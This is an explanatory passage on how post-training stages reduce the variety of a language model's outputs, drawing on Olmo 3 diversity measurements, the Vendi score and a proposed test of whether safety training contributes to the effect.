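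An outside evaluator who compares two released models sees the combined effect of training, instructions and filters. To measure the effect of training alone, the evaluator should use the API without added instructions and record which model wrote each answer, if the developer discloses it. The evaluator should count answers from a fallback model separately, because they are neither refusals nor evidence of how safety training changed the main model's writing.

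### Less variety across answers

Training can also make a model's answers more alike, and a judge that reads one answer at a time can't detect this. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell) gives the example of three two-sentence stories about a doctor and a family member. In all three the doctor is called Amelia, and in at least two she is caring for her elderly or sick father. Each story might deserve a good mark by itself, even though the three together offer little variety.

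Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this with Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy answer every prompt 16 times, then used two measures of how much the meanings of the answers differed. One is the average distance between pairs of answers, where 0 means that they are all the same. The other, the Vendi score, estimates how many really different answers there are:

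Vendi score = e^H, where H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

The λᵢ come from a table of similarities between the answers. In the simplest case, the answers form groups of identical texts, the groups have nothing in common, and the λᵢ are the groups' shares of the answers. Sixteen stories in two groups of eight get a score of 2. If the groups have 12 and 4 stories, the score drops to 1.75 because one plot dominates.

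For short stories, the untrained base model had a Vendi score of 6.9 and an average distance of 0.54. After full training, two versions of the model had scores of about 2.6 and distances of about 0.20, a 63% loss of diversity. A model judge still preferred their stories to the base model's in more than 97% of pairs. This isn't surprising, since a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions, but a developer who looked only at the win rate would miss the loss of diversity.

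Counting different words would also have been misleading. One version's stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on a measure of vocabulary variety, but the trained model was telling similar stories in more varied language.

The two versions went through the same kinds of training on different data. The "Think" version first learned from step-by-step answers written by two other models, and the "Instruct" version learned from a broader mix. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, averaged over 15 tasks.

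| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | −62% | −38% |
| Preference optimisation on pairs of answers | −4% | −23% |
| Reinforcement learning | +4% | −5% |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

This helps explain why earlier studies blamed different stages of training. Slocum and colleagues blame preference training and cite work that found no loss of variety in models trained only on example answers. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* found the reverse in two early OpenAI models, where the one trained on examples lost more variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on examples can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. If the data matter as much as Karouzos and colleagues suggest, all three results could be right.

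None of this isolates the effect of safety training. Preference data mostly record which answers people like, and people tend to like what is familiar. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which follows fiction through the same stages of training, cites a study by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the recurring names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data. Safety examples could add to this repetition, for example if a model learned to avoid violent plots and reused a few gentle ones, but this explanation is untested here.

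A matched pair of models could test this. Each model would write 16 stories for every prompt, and the evaluator would compare both their quality and their variety. The quality scores are essential because more varied mistakes also make a model's answers more varied. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss in variety remained on a test of following instructions but only 38% on a coding test, where most of the lost variety was in wrong code. They could separate correct answers from wrong ones because a program can check both tasks. For stories, readers or a judge would have to decide which of the lost plots were worth keeping.
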